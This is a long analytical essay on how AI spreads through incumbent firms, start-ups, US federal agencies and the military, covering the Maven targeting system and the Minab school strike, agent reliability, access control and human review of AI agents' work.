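An incumbent that has missed a technology can buy a firm that has it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004), in *Mergers as Reallocation*, argue that mergers spread new technology much as the entry and exit of firms do. Their model predicts that exits rise before mergers do, and data from the spread of electricity and computers support this. Google bought YouTube after failing to develop something similar, according to Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*.

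Incumbents can also copy new firms' products. Snap's disappearing messages attracted young users very quickly, until competitors introduced similar features. AI may make small firms more vulnerable to copying. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which classifies how organizations use AI, argues that the applications small firms can afford are also the easiest to copy. A firm can defend itself by building the system in-house, so that competitors can copy only the idea, but small firms find that step the hardest.

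Large firms have far more to spend. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), firms that had employed AI specialists at any time from 2010 to 2022 spent about 46 times as much on research as firms that had not. Research-heavy firms are more likely to employ specialists of any kind, so the ratio exaggerates AI's role in the difference. Established firms have also come to hold a larger share of patents, both by producing them and by buying them from others, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023). Some of this spending benefits everyone. Research on patents summarized by the Cato Institute (2024) found that the very largest firms experiment a lot and produce influential new combinations of technologies.

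The strongest opposing evidence comes from *Does Creative Destruction Really Drive Economic Growth?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, NBER, 2017), which covers most of the private economy. It attributes 65% of American growth from 1976 to 1986 to incumbents improving their own products, and 27% to firms taking over each other's markets. From 2003 to 2013, the shares were 77% and 19%. Computing was spreading during both periods, yet incumbents' own changes mattered more than replacement. However, the researchers inferred these shares from changes in firms' employment, assuming that losing a market causes large job losses. An incumbent that lost customers gradually might therefore look like one that was slowly changing itself.

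### Incremental uses and novel uses

Incumbents and new firms tend to find different uses for a technology. *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin, 2025) divides uses of the web and smartphones into two kinds. Incremental uses, such as a shop's app, add to an existing business at low cost and risk. Novel uses create a new product or service, cost more and usually fail. Netflix, for example, needed more than seven years to find a reliable way to stream films.

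If incremental uses grow out of existing assets, a firm's gains from them should be proportional to its existing business. The researchers tested this on more than 2,000 American radio stations and found that stations with more listeners in 1993 had larger online audiences in 2013. Large newspapers gained somewhat more than in proportion to their size. By 2013, nobody in radio had found a successful novel use.

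The researchers then classified 2,400 leading websites and apps from 2013. Incremental uses occurred in many industries and regions but made up about 6% of the value. Even if all the uncounted value at smaller firms came from incremental uses, the incremental share would be under 18%. Novel uses arose mainly where technical and commercial specialists already lived, such as San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Los Angeles. Retail and four media and entertainment industries accounted for 97% of the value of novel uses, and most of manufacturing and health care were absent.

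These figures count value to the firms, so they leave out savings that competition passed on to customers. Google and Amazon created or bought many of the novel uses, so these did not come only from start-ups. If AI follows the same pattern, most incumbents will use it to modestly improve what they already do, and new firms will transform a few industries but barely affect many others.

### Small teams and AI products

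Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared AI-native firms with others among start-ups from Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises new companies, and among a wider group of American firms that first raised venture capital from 2020 to 2024. In the Y Combinator group, the average AI start-up had about 13 workers and the average non-AI one about 42, according to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Most of that gap reflects differences in industry and age. Within the same industry and cohort, AI-native firms were 25% smaller than other firms in the Y Combinator group and 12% smaller in the wider one.

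Engineers made up a 13% larger share of staff at these firms, and managers and entry-level workers each made up a share about 15% smaller. The firms' hierarchies were about half a seniority level flatter. A flatter hierarchy matters little in a company of 13, where a proposal passes through few people anyway, and it is too early to know whether these firms will stay flat when they have thousands of staff.

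The teams were smaller because of what the firms sold. Firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than similar firms. At FazeShift, for instance, a team of ten handles invoicing and collections for other companies, and a conventional supplier would need many more people to do the same work. AI-native firms were also much more likely to name AI coding tools in their job advertisements, but this did not predict a smaller staff after Kim and Koning controlled for other differences.

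Investors valued AI firms in the wider group 76% more highly per employee. Having 12% fewer employees would raise value per employee by only about 14%, so most of the difference must come from higher valuations. Those valuations may reflect better prospects or just enthusiasm for AI, and they don't measure output.

A field experiment gives better evidence that AI itself improves results. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Koning and Dahyeon Kim gave some of 515 high-growth start-ups information about how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest. The gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the typical firm probably gained much less than the average.

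Both groups could already use AI, so the difference came from knowing where to apply it. Even small, new firms with few established processes to replace had missed profitable uses. The experiment included no large companies, but the same lack of knowledge could easily hold them back too.

Start-ups founded before ChatGPT also changed quickly. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups founded from 2018 to 2021, with an average of 11 employees. They used each firm's mix of jobs to estimate the share of its tasks that generative AI could affect. A firm with all of its tasks exposed to AI would have cut its staff by 8% relative to a firm with none exposed, and the cuts began within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. The average share was 31%, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. More exposed firms were also more likely to reach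 the top quarter for sales, though the researchers could match only 45% of the firms to sales records. Founders with a programming background made the largest cuts, so technical skill seems to have mattered as well as small size.

### Start-ups that nobody sees

Comparisons with start-ups are easily distorted because failed firms drop out of the data. Suppose 1,000 founders each start an AI company, 950 earn nothing and close, and 50 reach $10 million a year in sales. A list of surviving AI companies would show average sales of $10 million, but the average across all 1,000 is $500,000. An established company that compared itself with the list would conclude that it was far behind, and an employee thinking of leaving to start a company would be much too optimistic.

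Some comparisons define the AI-native group by its success. Okta, which sells login software, ranked the 30 business AI applications whose customer accounts had grown fastest from June 2022 to June 2026. It labeled an application "AI native" if its accounts had grown more than fourfold and "AI enhanced" if they had not. The AI-native products in that ranking grew faster by definition.

Kim and Koning avoid this mistake, but their data include only start-ups that entered Y Combinator or raised venture capital. The AI-native firms also hired people who were more senior, more often from elite universities and more often based in Silicon Valley, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. They may do more with fewer people partly because of whom they hire. The field experiment is stronger on this point because it randomly assigned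 which firms received the information, though all of them were already high-growth start-ups.

Failures matter less for how fast an economy absorbs AI. The 50 survivors in the example still have $500 million in sales, some of which would otherwise have gone to incumbents. A forecaster needs the combined market share of all new firms, but the closest available figure covers only sales of AI software to businesses. *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), by Menlo Ventures, an investor in AI start-ups, estimates that start-ups took 63% of revenue from AI applications, up from 36% a year earlier. The estimate is based on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers and a model of the market. When a bank buys AI software from a start-up, the start-ups' share rises even though no new firm has replaced the bank.

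However, established software companies are vulnerable. Ramp (2026) reported that businesses buying a type of software for the first time were turning to newer products, although Canva, an older design company, still dominated content creation.

### How long replacement would take

If AI-native firms have 0.1% of a market and double their share every year, they reach 51.2% after nine years (0.1% × 2⁹). Their share is only 6.4% after six years, so official statistics would show little for most of that time. If their share grows by 50% a year, they take about 15 years to reach half the market.

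Doubling also gets harder as the easiest customers run out. On an S-curve that starts at the same speed, new firms would take about ten years to reach half the market and about 13 to reach 90%. If the market grows by 10% a year, their sales have to grow by 120% a year to double their share each year.

How much the replacement of incumbents by new firms adds to AI adoption depends on how quickly incumbents change. The table assumes that incumbents have already converted 10% of the work suited to AI and are following an S-curve that reaches 90% about 22 years later. It also assumes that new firms use AI for all of that work from the start.

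| Years from now | New firms' share of the market | Incumbents' work converted | Whole market's work converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 17% | 18% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 23% | 26% |
| 7 | 12.8% | 31% | 40% |
| 9 | 51.2% | 40% | 71% |

New firms add three percentage points in year five and 31 in year nine. If incumbents instead converted as fast as the average American railroad switched to diesel, they would reach 91% by year nine on their own, and new firms would raise the total only to 96%. So replacement by new firms matters a lot over a decade if incumbents are slow, but hardly at all over three years.

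AI-native firms have not clearly doubled their share year after year in any market outside software. The Next Web reports a 94% increase in spending on AI-native products, but this measures sales of AI tools, not how fast AI-native insurers, for example, are taking customers from other insurers.

### Licenses, distribution, trust and capital

A new insurer in the United States needs permission from regulators in each state where it sells policies, and AI does little to speed up their decisions. Regulators also make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money. If that part is 10%, a bank needs $100 million from shareholders for every $1 billion it lends, however few people it employs.

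AI lowers the capital that lighter businesses need. In the field experiment, the informed start-ups sought 39.5% less outside investment than the others. Gupta and colleagues found that venture investors who had focused on markets more exposed to AI made 12% smaller first investments and 7% more investments overall. Those markets also had 6% more new firms. But part of the saving on staff goes to AI companies. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, writes that AI-native start-ups spend as much as before or more, because the cost of using AI models replaces payroll.

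The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that an inventor may lose the profits from an invention to whoever controls manufacturing, marketing and distribution, as Choo (2026) recounts in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*. An incumbent bank, for example, can quickly offer an AI assistant to millions of existing customers, while a start-up has to find customers first. Menlo Ventures lists distribution, data, customer relationships, sales teams and capital among the incumbents' advantages, but still finds start-ups ahead in AI applications. Those advantages seem to protect incumbents less in software, where a programmer can try a new tool in an afternoon, than they would in banking or medicine.

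Customers are also slow to trust a new firm with their savings or their health, because it has no record to judge. A start-up can avoid several of these barriers by selling its software to a licensed insurer instead of competing with it. The start-up's growth then depends on how quickly the insurer approves the purchase, connects the software to its old systems and persuades its staff to use it.

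## Government agencies and armed forces

American civilian agencies have mostly been slow to absorb AI, but the US military has moved quickly. One would expect public institutions to be slower than anyone else, because they are large and old, laws fix many of their procedures, and start-ups can't replace them if they fall behind. Civilian agencies plan their budgets a year and a half ahead, and most of their AI projects have not got past the pilot stage. More than half of the military's three million staff had used its new chatbot platform within nine months, and AI helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day. It did this without having replaced a targeting database from the 1980s, which press reports connect to one of the worst mistakes of the war.

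### From budget request to working system

Federal agencies start budgeting about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with technologists from eight agencies. For the year that starts in October 2027, an agency had to begin around April 2026, when it could only guess what AI would cost and be able to do 18 months later. The Technology Modernization Fund can provide money sooner and has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. But applicants have to write detailed multi-year plans and usually have to repay the money, and Congress let the fund's authorization lapse for two months before renewing it.

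The agency then has to buy the system, and its staff may not know enough to judge the bids. Officials told GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, that they had trouble getting data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals and understanding what AI would cost (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). The agencies GAO spoke with did not regularly collect or share lessons from earlier purchases, so one agency can repeat another's mistake. Hiring has done little to help. Brookings found only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026.

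Agencies must also complete security reviews. A cloud service needs authorization under FedRAMP, which requires most of the evidence at the start. The system also needs an "authorization to operate", which the agency grants after assessing it at a single point in time, and a major change usually triggers a new assessment. This process suits software that rarely changes. If a supplier released a major new version of its AI every four months and each assessment took three months, staff would have the latest version for only one month in four, and never if assessments took longer than four months.

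Agencies must also document the risks of "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision. They have to report how they tested the system, how they assessed its effects, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses they had already deployed in 2025. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, but the requirement clearly does not stop agencies from going ahead. It probably delays them less than the security review does, and it probably protects the public less than it was meant to.

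Agencies may even need permission to find out whether a system works. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to approve some surveys and forms before an agency sends them to the public, which can take six to nine months. If an agency wants to ask benefit claimants whether its chatbot helped them, the next version of the model could come out before OMB approves the survey.

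The budget cycle and a survey approval would take an agency 24 to 27 months if done one after the other, not counting the purchase or the security review. Many projects probably avoid part of this wait. Agencies can run some steps at the same time, and GAO found that suppliers sometimes introduced AI themselves.

Staff also have to be willing to use AI. Technologists who had expanded pilot projects told Brookings that having a supervisor who let them experiment mattered a lot, and White House directives under both Biden and Trump gave some of them official backing. But the Trump administration also explicitly linked AI to job cuts, which Brookings thinks may make employees more hesitant. The soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot had a similar reason to dislike a tool that saved their employer money.

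### What the official counts show

OMB publishes a yearly inventory of AI uses in federal agencies. The latest lists 3,611 uses in 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings puts the growth at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total. The space agency NASA accounts for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the increase, depending on which 2024 total is used. FedScoop reported that NASA's list grew by about 2,260% to 425 uses, which implies it listed only about 18 the year before.

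The inventory is a rough measure in other ways. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages as AI uses, and others did not. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts the Defense Department and lets other agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI in aggregate, so a chatbot that an entire agency uses every day may appear in less detail than a model that three analysts built.

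Large agencies report far more uses than small ones, and their lead is growing. Brookings grouped the agencies by number of employees:

| Agency size | Agencies reporting uses in 2025 | Average uses per agency, 2024 | Average uses per agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15,000 employees | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| 1,000–14,999 | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Larger agencies start using AI first, as larger private firms do, but in both cases this reveals little about depth of use. A small agency with 500 employees and five AI uses has one use for every 100 employees, while a large one with 60,000 employees and 211 uses has one for every 284. The inventory doesn't show which of the two has more of its staff working with AI.

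Nearly 60% of the AI uses whose stage Brookings could determine were still pilots or had not reached the pilot stage. That share is weak evidence of slow adoption, because the number of uses has grown fivefold since 2023 and most are therefore new. If the total doubles every year, half of all uses are less than a year old, and many would still be pilots even in an agency that moved quickly. Contractors' larger role in finished projects is a better sign of trouble. In-house teams and contractors had each developed about half of the uses that agencies had not yet deployed, but contractors had worked on 72% of those in full operation. Brookings offers two explanations. Agencies may have recently become better at building their own systems, or they may be able to build a prototype but need a contractor to put it into service. If the second explanation is right, the shortage of technical staff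 delays projects well after the purchase.

In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and their uses of generative AI grew ninefold. Officials told GAO that they struggled to comply with federal policies while keeping up with the technology.

Publicly owned power companies were slower than investor-owned ones to choose new boilers, and public employees also seem to be somewhat behind on AI. Gallup, the polling company, reports that federal and state workers have taken up AI rapidly over the past two years but still trail leading private industries. Those industries include the ones that sell or write software, so the gap does not show that a clerk in a benefits office uses AI less than a clerk at an insurer. Gallup thinks stronger guidance from managers would make workers use AI more often, which fits the finding that employer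 encouragement was the best predictor of whether workers used it.

The number of AI uses in a public service doesn't show whether the service got better, which can be hard to measure. Facial recognition has helped to shorten waiting times at airport security, but in a survey of more than 13,000 travelers, opinions of the security agency had improved because its officers communicated better. Brookings suggests that the technology may have freed officers to pay more attention to people. If so, facial recognition contributed to the improved opinions, but it would be easy to credit them to the officers' communication alone.

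### A chatbot for three million people

The Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. The department had 80,000 AI users at launch. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the number at 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users at the start of September, about 57% of the workforce.

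Getting so many people to start using a tool in nine months is remarkable for any employer, let alone one this large. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* attributes the growth to clearer rules on using AI and the addition of Google's Gemini. The type of tool probably helped too. GenAI.mil lets people chat, search the web and upload their own documents, so the department could offer it to everyone without first connecting it to thousands of old databases. JPMorganChase rolled out its assistant quickly in much the same way, after deciding how to protect its data.

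The platform had many users, but on average they used it lightly. In May 2026 it had 1.3 million users and had processed 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week for someone who joined at the start. The 1.5 million that The Next Web describes as daily users more likely includes everyone who has used the platform at least once. At even one prompt a day each, that many people would have sent 57 million prompts in 38 days.

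DefenseScoop reported that the speed of the rollout also led users and experts to raise security, safety and ethical concerns. Outsiders can use OMB's inventory to check civilian agencies' uses of AI, though incompletely, but they can't do the same for the department because it is exempt.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System, the military's best-known AI system, looks like an even faster case. It combines information from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also works out which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests how, including which weapons to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Planners can do in minutes what used to take hours or days. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which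 began on 28 February 2026. The total reached 13,000 within a month, O'Connor (2026) reported in Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

But the military had been working on Maven for almost nine years. The Pentagon launched the project with Google in 2017. Google withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and the data company Palantir took over, as Democracy Now! recounts. The military took about as long to absorb the system as the average American railroad took to convert to diesel, and only the final step, using it in a large war, was quick.

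How much the military gained is also unclear. By July, the commander of US forces in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". AI multiplied the number of strikes, an intermediate output, but the government did not get the result it wanted. Companies can make a similar mistake when they count AI-written code instead of finished products. Wars can drag on for many reasons, though, so this is not evidence that the campaign would have gone better without AI.

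### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, although other counts differ. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to American forces and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by 26 November it had not done so. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), published in September, the investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike.

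The most specific account of what went wrong concerns old databases and comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

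Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working with outdated information. That is compatible with the account of the databases, but it does not rule out that the AI contributed. According to The Decoder, Maven included Anthropic's Claude at the time, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A faster system can make more errors at the same error rate. If one target record in 1,000 is wrong and gets past every check, a campaign of 100 strikes will most likely hit no wrong target, while one of 13,000 will hit about 13. To keep the number of mistakes constant, checks would have to improve as fast as the pace of strikes increases.

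Military doctrine includes an optional process, called target vetting, for confirming that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The command reviewed its targets before the war, but reporters could not establish whether it used this process. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. The military therefore had an AI system that produced targets much faster but relied on an old database, and too few specialists to catch the errors. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot say how much each of these factors contributed.

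### Adopting too slowly or too quickly

The main argument for hurrying comes from the research group Forethought. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the federal government is falling behind the private sector, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to the gravest dangers from advanced AI. For example, a regulator whose staff read company filings by hand could not keep up if AI let companies submit ten times as many. Delay could also lead agencies to rush AI into use after a crisis. Partly for this reason, Vaintrob suggests preparing teams of experts in advance.

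The Pentagon's chatbot shows that a large public body can adopt some AI quickly, which weakens the claim that government is bound to fall behind. It does not address the main worry, because using a chatbot twice a week does not make an official better able to inspect a powerful AI system. The shortage of technical experts that GAO and Brookings describe is more relevant to that worry, and it supports Vaintrob's argument. One reader objected that *The AI Adoption Gap* says too little about the risks of adoption itself, such as the government becoming dependent on AI systems.

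The argument for caution is that people harmed by a government's mistakes cannot switch to another provider. Brookings points to widely publicized failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological harm, and the Dutch failure helped bring down a government. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the Minab strike resembles the kind of mistake the United States had recently been working to prevent. After a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon adopted a formal policy and hired about 166 people to carry it out. The plan was partly meant to make the military more effective, and it included instructions to use AI to reduce the risk to civilians.

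Fast adoption is also more dangerous if nobody checks the results. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that this lack of checking was the biggest risk, because a military that doesn't assess its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

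These concerns conflict less than they seem to, because a government can make some changes too slowly and others too quickly. The US military was years late in replacing its target database but quickly put AI on top of the old one. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, which might have flagged the school for a person to review. Adopting that kind of AI sooner would have added a check. A civilian agency would also add a check by using AI to look for errors in benefit decisions before using it to make them.

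The harder conflict is over approvals that take months but protect the public only some of the time. As in private firms, these delays are easier to justify when AI is used for targeting, policing or cutting off benefits than when it drafts memos. Waiting for a crisis to speed up approvals would be risky, because outside experts would face the same purchasing rules, security reviews and untrained staff. An agency that had already approved a system for small uses could expand it much sooner.

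## What changes when AI works as an agent

An AI agent can remove some of the obstacles that slow an organization down by writing the code that connects the agent to an old system and helping to document the procedures it will follow. It also creates work that a chatbot does not. Someone has to give the agent accounts and permissions, check hours of unsupervised work, and take responsibility for mistakes that have already taken effect. This oversight is probably harder for large organizations, which have more systems to protect and more people who might each assume that somebody else is checking.

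Large companies report using agents more than small ones do. But as of June 2026, even in organizations that paid for OpenAI's products, fewer than one in five active users had tried its agent in the previous four weeks.

### Long tasks and reliable work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by their time horizon. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, according to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). That is how long a skilled person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner.

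A bank or hospital cannot use an agent that fails half the time. METR's horizons for an 80% success rate are shorter, and even 80% is far too low for payments or prescriptions. The 27-hour tasks also have answers that researchers can check, but much office work does not. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

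A 50% success rate could also describe two different agents. One might always settle car claims correctly and always fail on flood claims, which would still help an insurer, because its staff could keep the flood claims. Another might get a random half of all claims wrong, so staff would have to check every one.

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to settle a claim and gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. An insurer with 1,000 claims a day would have about 180 with at least one mistake.

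| Steps in the task | Chance of no error at 99% per step | Chance of no error at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

For 99% of the 20-step claims to come out right, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects its own. Agents sometimes do, so actual success rates may be higher. A check that catches and fixes nine errors in ten moves an agent from the 99% column to the 99.9% column, the same improvement as using a model that makes a tenth as many errors. An insurer can therefore gain a lot of reliability from better checks without waiting for a better model.

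Average accuracy also doesn't show how much errors cost. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 errors in 100,000 payments, so both are 99% accurate. The first agent's errors cost $50 each to correct, or $50,000 in total. The second agent's errors cost $10 each, except for one that loses $1 million, so they cost the bank about 20 times as much. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, and warns that a more capable model is not automatically better on any of them.

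### Which obstacles get smaller

Compared with a chatbot, an agent changes the main obstacles roughly as follows. The evidence for some rows is thin.

| Obstacle | Effect of using an agent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setup cost | Lower | It can write custom software, though it costs more to run |
| Training staff | Mixed | People learn to start one quickly, but supervising several is a new skill |
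| Connecting old systems | Lower | It can write the connections, but it cannot repair every gap in the data |
| Unwritten procedures | Higher at first | It needs instructions in writing, which the organization can then reuse |
| Granting access | Higher | It needs accounts that can change records |
| Checking output | Higher | It does more work with nobody watching |
| Responsibility for errors | Higher | Its mistakes are actions, and several people may share the blame |

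Agents lower setup costs by making programming cheaper. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). But agents cost more to run than chatbots. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents need five to 30 times as much computing as chatbot queries. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

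Many companies also struggle to track or stop the spending. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), only 26% of leaders at large American companies said they could fully see what their AI systems cost to run. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), few organizations could halt use of the tools in less than several business days if AI spending exceeded its approved limit.

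Lower setup costs should help small firms catch up, even with higher running costs. In the earlier break-even example, a firm needed 200 workers to recover a $200,000 setup cost within a year. If an agent cut the setup cost to $50,000 but its running costs reduced the yearly gain per worker from $1,000 to $600, the firm would need about 83.

Staff can start using an agent quickly because they instruct it in ordinary language. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. OpenAI's own legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they generated with AI, and within another month about 75%. OpenAI ran training sessions at the time, and its staff know the technology unusually well, so this is close to the fastest change one could expect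 anywhere.

Supervising agents seems harder to teach. In KPMG's survey, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills as a top challenge in deploying agents. In one quarter, the share who blamed staff resistance on poor training fell from 53% to 27%, while the share who blamed added workload or complexity rose from 28% to 51%. Such large swings in so short a time, among only about 200 leaders, make the exact figures doubtful. KPMG also reports that 20% of employees resist agents, up from 5%, but it surveyed only leaders, so the figure is presumably the share of leaders who see resistance among their staff.

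Agents already do much of the work of connecting old systems. Users in organizations most often gave Codex tasks such as understanding existing code, configuring applications and testing changes. But in KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 58% of the leaders surveyed named data readiness and access as a challenge, more than named any other, and the share was 63% among banks. An agent can write a connection between two databases in an hour, but it can't tell which of two conflicting addresses is right if nobody recorded when the customer moved.

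Agents can also become legacy systems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users. Some teams kept older AI models running because a newer model could break an agent designed around its predecessor. A company with 300 agents might therefore face 300 small migrations whenever a supplier retires a model.

### Procedures that nobody has written down

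A new employee who doesn't know how the company handles a late invoice can ask a colleague, but an agent without instructions will more likely guess. Codex users can store such instructions as "skills", reusable files that describe how to do a task and sometimes come with software. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. It was 30.4% among users in organizations and 96.2% among OpenAI's own staff.

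Many of these skills come ready-made, such as those for handling PDF files. The skills that a team writes for itself, such as its rules for a recurring report, matter most for absorption. Johnston and colleagues found that organizational users relied on custom skills much more than individuals did, and suggest that written instructions are most useful where work depends on local conventions.

Large organizations have an advantage here because more people can reuse each procedure they write. Suppose a procedure takes 40 hours to write and test and saves ten minutes each time someone uses it. After 240 uses, it has saved as much time as it took to create. That takes less than a week if 300 people do the task weekly, but about a year and a half if only three do.

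An agent can draft the document from old emails and records, and people already use Codex to produce documentation. But the draft will leave out whatever staff never recorded, such as the fact that the electricity company's meters in one district read too high after a power cut. The experienced clerk still has to add what is missing, and may have the same reason to keep quiet as the cutters in Sialkot.

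### Access and mistakes that take effect

If a chatbot gives a clerk the wrong account number, the clerk may notice before paying. An agent with access to the payment system may pay the wrong account before anyone notices. The company can prevent this by withholding access, but then the agent can't do the integration work that makes it attractive.

To find customers whose numbers don't match across three of the electricity company's systems, an agent has to read all three, including the bank details that billing clerks aren't allowed to see. To correct the numbers, it has to change records, and one bad rule could alter 40,000 of them before anybody looks. A company can let the agent read everything but change nothing, so that it lists the mismatches and proposes corrections. That saves people the searching, but they still have to approve the changes. Pan and colleagues found that some developers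 limit their agents to reading, or give them only the access that a particular job requires.

Restrictions on agents are common, as EMA's survey showed, but companies don't always enforce them. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 99.7% of leaders said they had a formal policy on what data agents could reach. Blake reports that companies often lacked the technical controls to enforce it, and that agents often kept their login credentials after finishing the task that required them.

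The work of managing access grows with the number of agents and systems. If 5,000 employees each run three agents, the company has 15,000 more sets of access rights to grant, review and withdraw. A firm of ten with one shared folder has hardly any of this work, though it may also have nobody who would notice a leak. Better models will not remove the problem, because agents need more access to do more.

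### Checking the work

Companies have increased human checking as they have deployed more agents. In the first quarter of 2026, 63% of leaders said they required people to validate agents' output, up from 22% a year earlier, according to KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026). In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2025, more than three in five leaders gave lack of trust as their reason for keeping people involved, up from 45% a quarter earlier, the trade publication CIO Dive reported.

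Agents are changing what people check. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of leaders chose to have a person validate the agent's output without overseeing each action. That is reasonable for a report, because the reader can see the whole result. It works less well for a task that changes records along the way, because the final balance can be correct even if the agent made a wrong transfer and then another that canceled it out.

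Most agents in Pan and colleagues' study ran under much tighter supervision. The researchers surveyed developers between July and October 2025 and analyzed 86 systems in use or in a pilot. About 68% of the agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of making an error is 10% over ten steps, compared with 18% over twenty. A ten-step limit therefore helps a lot, but a person still needs to check the work. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

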